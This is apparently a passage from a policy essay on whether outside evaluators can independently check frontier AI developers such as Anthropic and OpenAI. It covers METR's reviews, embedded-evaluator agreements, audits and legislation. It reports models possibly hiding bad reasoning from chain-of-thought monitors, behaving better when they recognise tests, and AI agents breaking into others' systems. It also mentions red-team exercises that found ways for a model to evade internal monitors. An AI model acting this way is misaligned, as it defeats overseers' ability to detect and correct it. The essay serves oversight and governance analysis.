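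Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each release raises the total risk by 5%, which its developer doesn't consider meaningful, the total is 63% higher after ten releases. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival only partly limits this. If the rival's filter stops 80% of attacks and OpenAI's stops 99%, OpenAI could weaken its filter to 81% and still keep that promise, while letting through 19 times as many attacks. Its other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would probably rule this out, but OpenAI decides what "meaningfully" means.

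OpenAI already compares a model's help with weapons to that of the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't loosen when rivals release stronger models. It would help if OpenAI fixed a minimum standard for safeguards in the same way.

Under ALARP, comparisons with other companies mostly raise the standard. A plant can't justify removing a guard by pointing to another plant that has none, but it may have to add one if all similar plants have it. Under a comparable rule, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

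HSE can insist on this because its rules also bind a company's British competitors. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund reply that, by its own logic, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

### Setting the threshold, estimating the risk and judging the result

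In British industry, the regulator publishes the limits, the company estimates the risk, and inspectors can reject the estimate. A frontier AI developer largely does all three jobs itself, and a little leniency in each can make the release decision much more lenient.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how this can happen without bad faith. In July 2026 the company clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. It gave the plausible reason that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. But crossing it also activates Anthropic's promises to delay a model in certain circumstances, so the company that would bear the cost of a delay redefined what triggers it.

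The company's own experts then estimate the risk. In the August report, Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviews the misalignment assessment. Claude may well find errors that people missed, but models tend to favour their own answers, and this assessment is about the danger from Claude models. Finally, Anthropic's executives decide whether the assessment is adequate. Williams and Freund call this arrangement "grading its own homework". METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*), but the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication.

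Separating even one of the three jobs would help. A legislature could set the limit, as British ministers in effect did when they judged the risk at Canvey Island just tolerable. Until then, a developer could at least fix its thresholds before it tests a model and apply any later change only to the next model. This would prevent it from adjusting a threshold after seeing the result, though it could still set a lenient one at the start.

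## Can outside evaluators provide an independent check on AI developers?

Outside evaluators have found mistakes in developers' risk reports, and Anthropic has corrected some of them. But developers choose their evaluators and decide how much to show them, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have given an evaluator the power to stop a release.

Most of the record on outside evaluation comes from METR, the nonprofit that also surveyed developers' safety policies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement, explained that METR had piloted informal pre-release tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal arrangements with them. By October 2026, six of its employees had office space at Anthropic.

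### The first full review

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft of its pilot sabotage risk report, which Bowman and colleagues published that October. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using, so METR's verdict came too late to affect the models' release.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic shared the unredacted draft, a critique by one of its own teams and sample data from its tests. METR then sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and that METR had heard about every surprising feature that might make the model more capable. The checklist helps because an outsider can't search for everything, and a company is less likely to give a false written answer than to leave something out.

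The most useful correction came from a follow-up question and didn't require testing the model. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may stop writing about it and still misbehave. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked how Anthropic knew this, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

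METR had less success checking the answers with staff. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen what their employer had written. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

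Anthropic also asked METR to comment on its redactions. METR compared the full report with the public version and found that the cuts were small and clearly marked, and that they were reasonable because they protected commercial secrets or details that could help people misuse the models. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result, so it helps if an outsider has read the full text.

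An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so more than half of the original significant issues may no longer have appeared. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main remaining disagreement with Anthropic was about concealment. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that noticing a test might be simple enough to need no written reasoning, so a model could behave well during tests and leave no trace of why. METR thought this was unlikely for a model with Opus 4's limited abilities.

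A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for leaked secrets and not change the conclusions. That understanding worked well here but would be weak protection in a serious dispute.

### The same verdict on weaker evidence

METR reviewed three more of Anthropic's risk assessments over the following year. It agreed with the company's conclusion each time, but had growing doubts about the evidence.

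| METR's review | Verdict on the risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that it was low | A model might pursue bad goals without writing about them |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed that it was very low | The model might recognise the tests and behave better during them |
| May 2026, automated research | Agreed that it was very low | The report's evidence did not establish this |
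| October 2026, misalignment | Best guess was that it was low | Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk |

In March, METR found small instances of misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and inferred that there might be others. It said it was more confident in its verdict because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

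The May review was harsher. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model and treated the results as evidence that the model could not automate research. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion, as did the absence of public reports of the model automating a whole field.

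In both cases METR relied partly on what had happened since the release. A reviewer deciding before a release doesn't have that evidence, so these verdicts are weak evidence of how confident she could be.

METR published two versions of each review, one assessing the report Anthropic first sent and one assessing the revised report, and recommended that readers use the first. If only the second were published, a company could fix the mistakes its reviewer found, and readers would never learn how many its own staff had missed. The two reviews also differed in scope. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not cover redactions, because Anthropic had not asked for comments on them.

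The October 2026 review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, covered the August risk report. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

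METR's four agreements in a row are better explained by the models' limited capabilities than by leniency, since METR freely criticised the evidence. As models improve, those limits will provide less reassurance, and METR's verdict will then depend on the safeguards and tests it found inadequate.

Evaluators can also test a safeguard directly by attacking it. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises. In one, reported in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In the other, reported in October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. In both exercises, the testers found new vulnerabilities that could let a misbehaving model escape notice.

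### When the best evidence is secret

A study METR published on 5 November 2026 of how fast Anthropic's models were improving made the limits of reviewing redacted evidence clearer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to three times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

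Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. On the same day, METR published a review of the August risk report's section on automated research. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

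Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep methods secret, but it also covers almost any strong evidence about acceleration, and the company decides where it applies. A second evaluator could read the full text under the same confidentiality terms and say publicly whether it supported METR's conclusions.

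The finding bears on one of Anthropic's own thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Cotra works at METR but was not describing an official METR finding. Only Anthropic can decide whether it has crossed the threshold and whether its promises to delay a model apply. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

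### Working inside Anthropic

METR did the November study under an older agreement. A newer idea is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories,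 but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

These rights are much stronger than those METR had for its October review, which Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

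Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to regulators permanently stationing inspectors in large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but overstates its power, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and a bank can't choose its regulator.

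METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has good reason for caution, since a detailed account of a filter's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the permission requirement also lets the company suppress an unfavourable verdict on one of the most dangerous things its models might do. Anthropic could protect the details and still give SecureBio the right to publish one sentence saying whether it found the safeguards adequate.

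Anthropic's largest arrangement is with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models and try to make them misbehave. The Standard reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

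More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, set out minimum conditions for independence in a public letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and should never make its pay depend on its findings. The letter doesn't rule out ordinary fees, so Faculty may meet the condition on pay. But a consulting company that plans to invest $1 billion alongside its client has a lot to lose if their relationship breaks down. Faculty could also end up reviewing its own work if it recommends fixes for the flaws it finds and later assesses whether those fixes work.

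### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to Amodei's pledge in September by promising evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Its earlier terms were restrictive. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary, and METR disclosed this condition at the top of the page.

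The new agreements give each organisation a separate task. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months. They will examine whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two organisations are still negotiating a second assessment, of the systems that monitor models.
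- Transluce will spend about six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. A further eight weeks or so are planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

Transluce's second assessment comes closest to the sign-off, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results influence model release decisions. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

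Scope matters because the company can choose what an evaluator examines, even if it doesn't influence her findings. METR may set its own priorities within the training run, but it can't switch to another run that seems more worrying. Apollo can examine only agreed claims about agreed models and periods, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), and OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

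Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If OpenAI hasn't already approved her as a contact, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing it with her in substance, so she can't raise the problem privately. If she is an approved contact, Apollo can listen to her account but can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but might not know that it concerned the monitoring system.

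Members of Boeing's unit faced similar limits on contacting the FAA. The rule on confirmation is defensible because one employee's account can be wrong. The rule on unapproved contacts is harder to defend, since OpenAI may not have thought to approve the person who has bad news.

The two companies' terms differ most in staff access and publication:

| Evaluator | Access to staff | Right to publish |
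|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI approves contacts; Apollo can suggest names | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Within the agreed access | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
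| Transluce at OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings |

In every case the developer chose the evaluator and still decides whether to release the model. METR takes no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic, while Anthropic pays Faculty. It is less clear whether OpenAI pays its other evaluators, although thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

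### The argument over employee-like access

Critics said the November agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be able to talk to employees properly and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). People write on Slack about shortcuts, doubts and failed tests that never reach a formal safety document, so an evaluator who sees only documents written for her may not know what to ask.

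Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI has to approve each member of some of the teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the approved group. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, described the evaluators' access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for current safety claims.

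The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed sided with the critics. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. The three and OpenAI still disagree about why they were dismissed, and the dispute may make other employees hesitate to tell an evaluator anything that OpenAI hasn't cleared.

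OpenAI has some reason to be cautious about secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But Anthropic's terms show that a developer can protect its most valuable secrets and still let evaluators talk freely to staff. OpenAI can fairly call its agreements a pilot, and they give outsiders more access than they had before, but not employee-like access.

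More access would also require more people to use it, because an evaluator who can see everything may still read only a small fraction of it. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR staff and a colleague from another organisation had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' analyses often missed key details or were overconfident.

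### Doubts about METR

Critics question METR's independence from Anthropic in particular. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile commentary, repeats a *New York Post* report that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who once worked and shared a house with Amodei. The commentary also objects to both organisations' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long been interested in AI risks.

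According to its website, METR relies on donations and doesn't accept money from AI companies or employees of frontier developers. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy. However, AI companies give it significant free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR would lose something valuable if a company withdrew that access after a bad review.

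The personal ties may weaken METR's independence in appearance, but they don't establish that it has softened a verdict. In its May review, METR told Anthropic that the company's report failed to support its conclusion, which is evidence against that. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked together, so excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few experienced evaluators.

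METR examines misalignment at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its researchers overlook a kind of misbehaviour, they could overlook it at both companies. A second team with a different background would be useful even if nobody doubted METR's integrity. At OpenAI, Apollo's work on covert sabotage partly overlaps with METR's, which should help.

### Voluntary commitments and legal duties

ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. The accord calls for an internal control team, a board committee and independent assessments of safety controls. It gives the government a public promise to cite, but because it is voluntary, developers are free to interpret "independent" loosely. OpenAI can say that it has met its commitments to the White House even though it hasn't done what Altman promised.

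Anthropic's own policy also promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside reviews of its risk reports, as thezvi notes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one, which would take at least part of the decision away from executives, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York rely on disclosure instead. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also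 requires published frameworks, but incident reports are due within 72 hours.

A disclosure law helps when a company breaks a published promise and someone finds out. An auditor can find out sooner by requesting records the company would never publish. But annual audits suit financial accounts better than AI development, where companies release models every month or two. By the time an auditor examines a release decision, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

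A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model's most serious risks, in addition to the evaluations by its own staff. It may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. If it found no one, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but the company runs the search, so it has some influence over whether the search succeeds.

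### Grading the audits

Terms such as "independent assessment" can mean anything from a few days with a finished model to months inside a company. AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants to make these differences clear. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

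Under a scheme like this, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and its work inside Anthropic would receive different levels. A regulator could require a higher level for more dangerous models, as IEC 61508 does for assessors of industrial safety systems. The levels would mostly describe how much an auditor could see and how hard she would be to fool. A high level would not mean that the model was safe, though a company might let its customers think so.

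Accreditation would determine who may call themselves an auditor. In other industries, national services such as Britain's UKAS check whether inspection bodies are competent and impartial. An accreditor for AI could examine evaluators' finances, test whether they find known flaws, and withdraw approval from lenient ones. But it could not copy the existing rules unchanged, because they bar the strictest class of inspection body from using the kind of item it inspects. Applied to AI, that ban would exclude nearly everyone capable of evaluating a frontier model, including METR, which uses AI models in its daily work.

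Better testing methods could reduce how much an evaluator has to trust a developer. Google DeepMind researchers describe an arrangement in which the developer can't see the evaluator's test questions, so it can't train a model to pass them. The evaluator still depends on the developer to provide the same model that it will release.

Pooled funding would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any single developer. Developers might pay a fee based on how much computing power they use for training, and a public body could spend the money on evaluations. Donations alone may leave independent evaluators much smaller than those that developers pay. Anthropic's planned share of the Accenture project averages at least $200 million a year, while METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

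A funding pool would do little if developers could still choose which evaluators it paid, so evaluators would also need to be assigned at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. The pool's administrators could draw two evaluators from an accredited list and have both examine the same safeguard without seeing each other's reports. With only a handful of qualified organisations, a random draw might assign a specialist in model internals to a chemical-weapons filter, so each field would need its own list.

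### Who can stop a release

Evaluators today can put the most pressure on a company by publishing their findings. A critical report can embarrass the company, alert a regulator or support employees who wanted a delay. But it works only if the evaluator finishes in time and the company cares about the reaction.

Even a government evaluator can have little power to check a developer's claims. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI said it had then fixed a problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute couldn't properly test the final version, whereas an engineer who modified a relief valve after its inspection would normally have to show the inspector the new one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

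Amodei wants governments to be able to block releases, and says he argued for this publicly in June 2026, when few others in the industry did. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Amodei's exchange with Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies. Calvin objects that a bill Anthropic later drafted for Congress would make such a power very hard for the government to use and would stop states from blocking dangerous models themselves.

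A smaller step would be to require a developer to give evaluators the final version of a model and its safeguards, wait perhaps two weeks, and publish their verdict before releasing the model. The developer could still release it against their advice, but its chief executive would have to do so openly, as a British officer must when overruling a duty holder. A full veto would protect the public better if the evaluators were good. But it would also give developers a much stronger reason to choose lenient evaluators, so lawmakers would first have to stop developers from choosing their own.
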